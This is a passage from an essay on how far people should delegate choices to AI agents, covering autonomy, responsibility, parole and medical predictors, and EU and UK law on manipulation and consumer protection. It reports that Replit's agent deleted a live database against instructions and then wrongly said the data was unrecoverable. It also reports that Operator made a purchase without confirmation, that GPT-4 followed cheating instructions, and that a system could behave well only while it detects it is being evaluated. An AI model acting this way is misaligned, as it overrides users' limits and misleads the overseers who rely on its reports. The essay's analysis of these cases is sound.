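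Expected utility can't represent a choice between two careers when neither is better and they aren't equally good, because it gives each career a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. A program that scored the careers at 8.31 and 8.30 would recommend the first without showing that the choice was hard. On Chang's view, a person in this position can commit herself to one option, and her commitment gives her a new reason to choose it. If she commits herself to philosophy, she becomes someone for whom philosophy matters more. An assistant that chose for her might get her a career that was no worse, but she would not have committed herself to it.

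The £500 test isn't conclusive. One career may be much better for her, but if she doesn't know which, £500 won't help her choose either. She then needs information, which an assistant may have. She could also commit herself to a path that somebody else picked, as many people have done with careers their parents chose. Chang's argument is therefore a stronger objection to an assistant that settles such questions silently than to one that gives advice. A program could instead report that two options are too close to rank by the user's stated priorities, and leave the decision to her.

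### What people hand over

So far, people seem to use agents mostly for more ordinary matters. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) studied requests to the agent in Comet, Perplexity's web browser. Of these requests, 57% concerned either productivity and workflow or learning and research. Two narrower topics, courses and shopping for goods, accounted for 22%. By context, 55% of requests were personal, 30% professional and 16% educational.

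Perplexity's own staff worked on the study, and early users of a new browser are not typical of the public. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) notes that people in knowledge-intensive occupations account for most of Comet's use, and that such studies mainly cover platforms based in the United States. The study's categories also show little about how much authority people delegated, since a shopping request may be to compare blenders or to buy one.

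How much a user delegates depends on the software as much as on the request. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) rates Comet highest for operational independence among the agents it covers, because Comet runs on its own once a user starts it. ChatGPT Agent, by contrast, asks for approval before sensitive operations. The index found no published safety evaluations specific to Comet's agent and no third-party tests.

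### Delegation and honesty

Delegating a task can also change what people are willing to have done. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a game in which people report a die roll and earn more for higher numbers. Some participants reported the numbers themselves, while others delegated the reporting to a machine, and the way they instructed it varied.

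| How people took part | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote a rule for what to report after each roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data for the machine to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a goal between accuracy and profit | 12% to 16% |

Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows 2, report 6" can hardly avoid seeing that it is a lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the lying to the machine. Köbis and colleagues think this moral distance explains much of the effect. Ordinary requests to an AI agent are more like setting the dial, since users usually say what they want and let the agent choose the steps.

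Human helpers were less likely than machines to cheat when instructed to. When the researchers passed on instructions to cheat fully, people complied in 42% of cases and GPT-4 in 93%. Both nearly always followed honest instructions. Of the safeguards Köbis and colleagues tested, the most effective was an explicit ban on cheating in that particular task, placed in the user's instructions. This offers little protection against users who want to cheat, because they have no reason to add the ban.

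The stakes were small and no identifiable person lost money, so the percentages may not carry over to tax returns or insurance claims. Still, the order of the results suggests that a company that wants its staff to stay honest when they use agents should have staff approve the specific statements an agent will make, not only its sales target.

### A goal is not a grant of authority

A user may give an AI agent more power than she means to. In February 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs available for delivery. It bought a dozen for $31.43, including fees and a tip, without asking him to confirm. The purchase went beyond his request. His saved card made it possible but didn't mean he had agreed to it.

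In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from the software company Replit. The agent deleted a live database after he had told it to make no more changes, then wrongly reported that he couldn't restore the data. A technical barrier between the agent and the live data would have helped, and Replit announced one afterwards. Better wording alone wouldn't have been enough, because the instruction was already clear.

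In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) distinguish delegating a job from only splitting it into steps, because the delegator also has to settle who has the authority to do what and who answers for the result. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without question. An AI agent's zone is wide, because the agent complies with any instruction that doesn't set off a safety rule.

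This matters more when agents pass work to other agents. Suppose each hand-off preserves what the user meant 95% of the time, and errors are independent. After five hand-offs, there is about a 77% chance (0.95⁵) that her intention is intact. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want agents to stop and ask when a request is permitted but ambiguous. Too many questions would again lead users to approve everything, so an agent would need to ask only before steps with serious consequences.

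### Who answers for what an agent does?

Kuipers proposed in 1976 that a human is responsible for anything a machine does until somebody can say what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility. He recognised that this rule is difficult because computers can act in ways nobody anticipated. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". Their makers can't foresee what they will do and their users can't fully control them, so it seems unfair to blame either.

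One answer is that people can be responsible for a risk they chose to take. The owner of an untrained dog can't predict who it will bite, but she decided to let it off the lead. Similarly, OpenAI chose to release an agent that could buy eggs Fowler hadn't chosen. This argument is strongest when the delegator understood the risk and could have reduced it, and weaker for a user who believed a company's promise that the agent would always ask first.

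Naming a responsible human can also create a scapegoat. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A supervisor with two seconds to approve each payment would be in this position. Responsibility should therefore go to people with the time, information and power to prevent the harm. In this case, they may be the managers who set the supervisor's pace.

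### Four proposals for drawing the line

In *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) surveyed people about delegating 100 tasks to AI. They considered four factors: a person's motivation to do the task, its difficulty, its risk and their trust in AI. Respondents seldom wanted AI to take complete control and usually preferred it to assist while a person led. Trust was the factor most closely associated with their preferences. However, what people wanted in 2019 may differ from what they ought to want, and both good marketing and good performance can raise trust.

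*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant whose views the agent seeks, approver or observer. It treats the level of autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a company can build a very capable agent that still works under close direction. The scale makes it easier to describe what a product does, but it isn't a guide to which level suits a parole board.

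*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), by Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues, opposes agents that can write and run their own code without human constraints. It argues that risks to people grow with the control they give up. It cites a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated a large Soviet missile attack and people discovered the error by checking other sources. A critic can answer that human control has risks too, since tired drivers kill people. That reply supports giving machines particular tasks under tested conditions more strongly than it supports building an agent with no fixed limits, because nobody can test such an agent in every situation it might enter.

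Tomašev and colleagues match oversight to the task instead of setting a general limit on delegation. Two of their criteria, verifiability and reversibility, are especially useful. A computer can check a mathematical proof step by step, so a user can accept one from an agent she doesn't trust, whereas checking open-ended research takes expert labour. An agent might draft emails freely but need permission to send them, because sending can't be undone.

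Checking an agent's work can also take so much time that delegation is pointless. If an agent takes 60 important actions an hour and a person needs three minutes to check each one, checking that agent would occupy three people full time. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a human may therefore be cheaper for high-stakes work.

All four proposals consider stakes in some form, and none treats capability as sufficient. They differ over value judgements. Tomašev and colleagues want people to specify the values in subjective tasks and doubt that society will ever let agents make moral decisions on their own. Lubars and Tan include motivation as a factor, which covers Danaher's point that some tasks are worth doing for their own sake. Skill loss is less prominent in a scale like Feng's, although an observer's skills will fade faster than an operator's.

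Most of these criteria also take the point of view of whoever delegates, but the decision may affect someone else, as with Prunkl's loan applicant. A bank could easily verify an agent's decision that the applicant has no way to challenge. She needs to be able to contest it, which requires reasons she can understand, a person with the power to change the decision, and enough time to object.

### Groceries, parole and a patient's wishes

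The table applies the main criteria to three very different tasks.

| Criterion | Grocery order | Parole decision | Predicting an incapacitated patient's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Low, apart from allergies | A prisoner's liberty and other people's safety | Life, death or unwanted treatment |
| Reversibility | Mostly reversible | Nobody can give back years in prison | Often irreversible |
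| Value judgement | Taste and budget | How to weigh liberty against risk | The patient's own values |
| Contestability | The shopper can complain | The prisoner needs reasons and an appeal | The patient can't object, but her family can |
| Accountability | The shopper, within the limits she set | The parole board | The doctor and the patient's representative |
| Skill loss | Minor for most people | Members may stop weighing evidence | Families may stop discussing wishes |

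A shopper can reasonably let an agent place her weekly order if she sets a spending limit and can return mistakes. How much freedom the agent should have varies even within one order. It can swap one brand of rice for another without asking, but if her son is allergic to nuts, it should get her approval for any substitution that could contain them. If she enjoys choosing vegetables at the market, she has a reason to keep doing that herself, however good the agent is.

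There is a serious case for using predictions in parole decisions. Berk (2017), in *An impact assessment of machine learning risk forecasts on parole board decisions and recidivism*, studied forecasts given to members of Pennsylvania's parole board. The overall release rate didn't noticeably change, but the board released a different mix of prisoners and re-arrests seem to have fallen. Laqueur and Copus (2022), in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, estimated that New York's board could have more than doubled its release rate without raising the arrest rate. Their estimate depends on predicting how prisoners who were denied parole would have behaved if released, which nobody could observe. If it is even roughly right, many people lose years of freedom because boards rely on unaided human judgement.

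A prediction still can't say how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a board compares the harm of keeping someone in prison (H) with the harm of a new offence (L). It would release a prisoner if the probability p of a new offence satisfies:

p × L < H

If the board counts an offence as five times as bad as continued imprisonment, it releases prisoners whose risk of offending is below 20%. If it counts an offence as ten times as bad, the limit falls to 10%. A prisoner with a 15% risk would be released under the first weighting but not the second, even though the forecast is the same. Following Weizenbaum's distinction, a program can apply the limit, but people who answer to the public should choose it.

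The formula also leaves out what a prisoner deserves and whether he has changed. Someone whose risk score comes from his age and neighbourhood can make the same complaint as the spectators who paid. A board could therefore use a forecast as one piece of evidence, tell the prisoner what went into it and let him reply. But if the board nearly always follows the score, the hearing protects him very little. Its members could record their own view before they see the forecast, and publish how often the two differ.

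The patient's case is different because the aim is to respect her values when she can't state them. Doctors usually ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed studies that compared relatives' predictions with patients' own answers about imagined situations, and found that the relatives were right 68% of the time. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a language model on a patient's writings, records and earlier choices to predict her wishes.

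The proposal has an advantage over Weizenbaum's computer judge because it draws on the patient's values instead of replacing them. But Earp and colleagues argued that the system was feasible without showing that it predicts patients' choices better than relatives do. Digital twins have a mixed record, which is a reason for caution. A patient's emails may also contain little about ventilators, and people's views of life with an illness often change once they have it.

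Some objections would apply even to an accurate predictor of patients' preferences. Nathaniel Sharadin (2018) criticised an earlier proposal that relied on what similar patients wanted, arguing that bare statistics are the wrong kind of reason for a decision about one person. Training a model on the patient's own words partly addresses this objection. Jakob Mainz (2023) points out that some patients may not want a predictor to influence their treatment. A system that respected such a patient's preferences about surgery but ignored their preference not to have a predictor involved would defeat its own purpose.

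A model's prediction could still help a relative without replacing her. Suppose a treatment decision has two equally likely answers, and the relative and the model are each right 68% of the time, with independent errors. They would agree in about 56% of cases, and when they agreed, they would be right about 82% of the time. When they disagreed, both answers would be equally likely, and the doctor would know to look for more evidence. Their errors may well be correlated, because both may rely on things the patient said before falling ill, and their agreement would then be weaker evidence that they were right.

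A grieving family could find it very hard to question a model that wrote "please let me go" in the patient's own style. It would be easier for them to challenge a plain estimate of what she would want, shown with the passages it is based on. While she is well, the patient could say whether she wants such a prediction, which of her writings the model may use and who has the last word. If she chose her daughter, her daughter could reject the prediction because her mother had changed her mind in a conversation that nobody wrote down.

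## How do law and design protect people's choices?

A patient can decide in advance how her doctors may use a model of her wishes, but a shopper has less say over an assistant owned by a company that may also take money from sellers. Laws can limit what the company does, and good design can help the shopper notice an unsuitable choice before it costs her money.

### The EU ban on manipulative AI

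Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that manipulate people in seriously harmful ways. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Partly because the fines are so high, the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, adopted on 4 February 2025, recommend reading the ban narrowly. The guidelines are not binding, as Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory notes.

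To apply the ban, an authority has to establish four things:

- The AI system used a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
- The technique materially distorted someone's behaviour, or had that aim.
- It did so by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision, so that she chose something she would not otherwise have chosen.
- This caused somebody significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

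In the earlier example, Ben's chatbot gave him true reasons to buy its sponsor's mattress but disclosed the sponsorship only in its terms of service.

A chatbot that falsely claimed to be impartial would clearly be using a deceptive technique. A chatbot's failure to disclose a sponsor is harder to classify, although EU judges have held in consumer cases that accurate information can mislead if a company presents it in a distorting way. The guidelines also cover manipulation that nobody intended, such as when a system learned manipulative techniques from its training data or because people gave it better ratings for using them. They exempt incidental manipulation, provided the company took suitable precautions.

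An authority could test for distorted behaviour with an experiment. Suppose 30% of customers who use a neutral chatbot choose the sponsor's mattress, compared with 50% of those who use the sponsored chatbot. The sponsorship then changed the choices of at least 20 in every 100 customers, even if nobody can tell whether Ben was one of them. That could be enough, because the Commission interprets the law as requiring only that a technique be capable of distorting behaviour. The authority would normally consider the average member of the targeted group, but it can consider one person if the system tailors its influence to that person.

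The Commission considers a decision informed only if the person knows the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect their behaviour. Ben knew the mattress's main drawback but not that the chatbot had a reason to favour it, so an authority could argue that his ability to decide was impaired.

Significant harm is the hardest element to prove in his case. Suppose he paid €80 too much for a mattress he could have returned. Under the guidelines, authorities should consider how severe and reversible the harm is, how vulnerable the victims are and how many people it affects. A million customers who each lost €80 would lose €80 million in total, but the guidelines also require the effect on each individual to be material and significant, so adding up small losses probably isn't enough. Significant harm would be much easier to prove against an agent that steered people's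 life savings into a bad fund.

The ban therefore protects people only from serious harm done through manipulation. One of the Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. It falls outside the ban because the smokers' discomfort is temporary and their health improves. Someone who values autonomy for its own sake could still object that the chatbot influenced the smokers without their knowledge.

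Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only where there is distorted behaviour and significant harm, but the system need not impair people's ability to make an informed decision. An example from the guidelines is an algorithm that targets advertisements for predatory loans at people in poor neighbourhoods who are desperate for money. Being deeply in debt can count as a specific economic situation, but loneliness can't count as a specific social or economic situation because anyone can be lonely. An app that exploits loneliness may still break the ban in Article 5(1)(a).

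China's separate rules for AI services that imitate human personalities, such as companion chatbots, took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 prohibited providers from encouraging suicide or self-harm or manipulating users' emotions. It also prohibited them from leading users into unreasonable decisions through algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or "emotional traps". That wording would cover small harms that the EU ban misses, but it would also let officials judge which decisions are unreasonable, and people can make unreasonable decisions without being manipulated.

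### What consumer law adds

Ben would have a better chance under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which has no threshold of significant harm. A misleading practice breaches the directive if it is likely to lead the average consumer to make a purchase she would not otherwise have made. The directive also bans search results that hide paid advertisements or payments for a higher ranking. A company might argue that one recommendation in a conversation is not a search result, but it would still have to comply with the directive's general ban on leaving out important information.

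In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer and competition law, sees large potential benefits in AI agents. An agent could watch energy tariffs, cancel unused subscriptions and switch insurers, which would especially help people who lack the time or confidence to do this themselves. The CMA also warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant". It could steer customers towards products that earn its maker more, and detailed personalisation could make the steering harder to see.

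The CMA also worries that people who delegate for a long time will become worse at spotting an agent's mistakes. They may find it hard to switch, because a rival agent would lack their stored preferences and history. These are mostly forecasts. The CMA says the agents that consumers encounter today have narrow tasks and often ask for confirmation.

The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance for businesses published the same day, explains how existing law applies. A business is responsible for what its agent does as it would be for an employee, even if another company built the agent. It could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. A service that uses an agent to compare deals should disclose how much of the market it has searched, how it ranks the results and what links it has with suppliers.

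Under this guidance, Ben should be told about the sponsor. But the chatbot would not have to find him the best mattress, since a business can treat customers fairly without putting their interests ahead of its own.

### When a machine makes the decision

Other rules protect people when someone else uses a machine to make decisions about them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An automated loan refusal can be such a decision. Article 22 doesn't cover Ben's purchase, because he made that decision himself.

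The right does not apply when a decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If a company relies on a contract or on consent, it must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a contract could justify an automated decision even if a human could have made it instead.

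A bank might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each refusal. The EU's Court of Justice addressed a related problem in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would owe her no safeguards even though it knew how the score worked, and the bank would owe them but might not be able to explain the score.

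The ruling leaves unclear how strong the reliance must be. A bank that turns down 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores would probably meet the test, while one that turns down 60 after looking at their accounts might not. In February 2025, the court added that a person is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind such a decision. A complicated formula alone would not be enough, because the person could hardly use it to contest the decision.

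A California law of September 2026 forbids employers to leave the decision to fire someone to AI alone. How much such a rule protects workers depends on what the human has to do, because a manager who approves a list of names without reading the files isn't exercising any judgement.

Article 14 of the AI Act is meant to keep human oversight from being a formality. Companies must design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, guard against trusting them too much, and override or stop them. High-risk uses include employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review.

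Drawing on a workshop with 30 experts, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) write in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* that an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for passing on or correcting a problem. A loan officer lacks the information if she sees only a score, and lacks the authority if she needs her manager's permission for every exception. AI agents make oversight harder because the crucial mistake may lie in an earlier step, recorded in a log that another company controls.

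The oversight duty does not apply yet because the AI Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The new dates depend on whether the system stands alone or is part of a product such as a medical device (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The amendment also added bans, which Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, lists in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. It did not postpone the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI (COBALT, *Digital Omnibus on AI*).

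| Part of the AI Act | Main content | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | Bans on harmful manipulation and exploitation | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 50 | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Additions to Article 5 | Bans on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Article 14, stand-alone systems | Human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
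| Article 14, systems in products | Human oversight | 2 August 2028 |

An ordinary shopping agent is not on the high-risk list, so Article 14 will not help Ben in 2027 either. Article 50 requires that he be told he is talking to a machine, but not who pays for it.

### Do consent and disclosure work?

Many of these rules depend on people reading something or agreeing to it. Explicit consent can justify an automated decision under the GDPR. The Commission's guidelines would allow a language course to use subliminal techniques if learners freely agreed to them. The CMA's guidance relies heavily on disclosure.

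People rarely read the terms they accept. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked about 48,000 households' visits to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those spent too little time on it to have read much. Few people will therefore see a sponsorship that is mentioned only in such a document.

A prominent notice may not be enough either. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When the researchers disclosed this conflict of interest, the advisers exaggerated more. The people they advised didn't correct for it enough and made worse estimates than people who weren't told about the conflict.

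The advisers may have felt free to exaggerate because they had given fair warning. A chatbot has no conscience, but a company that labels the chatbot's advice "sponsored" might take less care over how it trains it. The people receiving the advice knew the direction of the bias but not its size. Ben would have the same problem with a notice that reads "we may earn a commission". A notice that reads "we earn €45 if you buy this mattress and €20 if you buy the next one on the list" would help him more.

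Disclosure can also work through people other than the buyer. Journalists, regulators and competitors can compare what a company discloses with what its agent recommends, even if no customer ever does. This is a good reason to require disclosure, but it doesn't show that customers are protected once they have seen it.

### Pauses and rejected options

An agent can make people stop before an important step. In the CMA's example, a shopping and finance agent requires the user to confirm high-risk actions and alerts them before doing anything irreversible. Some evidence suggests that even short pauses change behaviour. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023) studied 280 people who used a phone app that made them wait briefly before opening distracting apps such as Instagram, then let them change their minds, which they did 36% of the time. However, they had installed the app because they wanted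 to use their phones less, and people who never asked for a pause may just click through it.

Pauses also take time, so an agent should pause only when a check is worth it. Suppose a check takes 20 seconds of a shopper's time, which she values at €18 an hour, so it costs her 10 cents. The agent makes a mistake in 2% of its purchases, and she catches half of them. For a €5 snack, the check saves her an average of 5 cents (0.02 × 0.5 × €5), less than the 10 cents it costs. For a €900 flight that she can't cancel, it saves an average of €9. The agent should therefore buy the snack without asking but ask about the flight.

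Showing rejected options would help with a filter like Chloe's, which hid 160 hotels, but a button to reveal them might not be enough. Ursu (2018) used data from a period when the travel website Expedia showed some customers hotels in random order. Hotels near the top got more clicks, but once a customer had clicked on a hotel, its position had no effect on whether she booked it. This suggests that people judge the options they look at fairly well but don't look far down the list.

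An agent could instead show two randomly chosen rejects next to its recommendations, with its reasons for rejecting them. If Chloe would have considered 5 of the 160 hidden hotels, two random ones would seldom include any of those five. But over 20 such searches, she would have about a 72% chance of seeing at least one mistake (1 − (155/160)⁴⁰), and could then correct the filter. The choice has to be random because an agent that picked its own examples could pick the worst hotels to make its recommendations look good.

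### Asking instead of recommending

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, argues that as life gets more complicated, people may be unable to cope with all their choices without AI, but if AI guides them with defaults and recommendations, somebody else's priorities will shape where they end up. He calls this "autocomplete for life". He proposes an assistant that asks questions and helps its user reason, as Socrates did with his companions.

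Defenders of nudges reply that some influence is inevitable. An employer has to enrol its staff in a pension plan by default, leave them out by default, or force them to choose. Koralus answers that a choice can have a frame without anyone designing it to produce a result, just as many old towns grew without a planner. He adds that for many decisions, people choose roughly the same way however the options are presented. This reply is reasonable for choices in general but weaker for shopping agents, because a company has to program or train the agent to put products in some order.

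Koralus argues for his idea without testing it, but an experiment by Danry and colleagues (2023) gives it some support. They asked 204 people to judge whether the reasoning in short statements was sound. Participants whose AI system asked questions to draw attention to the gap in the logic did better than those whose system only told them whether the reasoning held.

Choosing a mattress differs from spotting a bad argument because there may be no right answer. Questions can also steer a customer. Asking "How much is a healthy back worth to you?" prepares her for a high price, and an assistant that never asks about her budget may keep her from thinking about it. Few people want to answer a series of questions before buying washing-up liquid. Questions seem most useful for expensive or personal choices where the user hasn't yet worked out what she wants.

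### Testing before release

Before releasing an agent, a company could test whether it manipulates people. The test should measure customers' choices as well as the agent's wording. As in the trial with analysts, a coin toss could decide, for each test customer, which of two equally good mattresses earns the agent a commission. If the commission has no effect, customers should choose that mattress about half the time. With 1,600 customers, chance alone would move the result more than 2.5 percentage points from 50% only about one time in 20, so the test could detect even a modest bias.

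An agent might behave better in a test than in a shop. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a system that detects when it is being evaluated and stops its undesired behaviour until the evaluation ends. A company would therefore need to repeat the measurement with real customers. The AI Act's exemption for research and development before release would not cover this real-world test, so the Act's ban on harmful manipulation could apply.

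### A duty of loyalty

Some legal scholars want to go beyond fairness and disclosure. Jack Balkin proposed in 2016 that companies that hold people's personal data should owe those people duties like those of a doctor or lawyer. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog later developed this idea into a duty of loyalty, which would forbid the companies to use people's data or design services in ways that conflict with those people's best interests.

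For a personal agent, the duty of loyalty would mean ranking products by how well they suit the user, not by what they earn. The agent would not be allowed to tell a seller that the user is willing to pay €1,000, or to hide a cheaper offer to protect a business partner. If it couldn't search part of the market, it would have to say so. Ben's chatbot could comply with a disclosure rule by naming its sponsor, but it would still break the duty of loyalty if it recommended the sponsor's mattress over a better one.

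Lina Khan and David Pozen (2019) objected that duties to users conflict with the business model of companies that depend on advertising. Their managers also owe duties to shareholders, who gain when users see more advertisements and reveal more about themselves. One answer is that a company must obey the law even when this lowers its profits, so lawmakers could put the duty to users first. That would resolve the legal conflict, but someone would still have to pay for the agent.

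Suppose Ben's agent earns a 5% commission, so it gets €45 if he buys a €900 mattress and €20 if he buys a €400 one that would suit him just as well. A flat fee of €20 for any mattress would remove the incentive to favour the expensive one. The agent would still earn nothing by recommending a shop that pays no commission, or by telling him to keep his old mattress. A monthly subscription paid by Ben would remove all these conflicts, but people who couldn't afford one might have to use an agent that still has them.

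Regulators have tried both approaches in financial advice. EU law requires insurance sellers to act in their customers' best interests but still lets them take commissions. The UK banned commissions on new investment advice to ordinary customers from the end of 2012. A review for the financial regulator two years later found that sales of products that used to pay high commissions had fallen, which suggests that the commissions had influenced the advice. Critics feared that people with small savings would no longer get advice because they would have to pay for it directly. This might be less of a problem with AI agents, which cost far less per customer than human advisers.

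Lawmakers would also have to decide which of a user's wishes the agent should be loyal to. If the smoker in the earlier example has told her agent that she is trying to quit, a loyal agent would not reorder cigarettes. If it has only her purchase records, it would have to ask her whether to reorder them.
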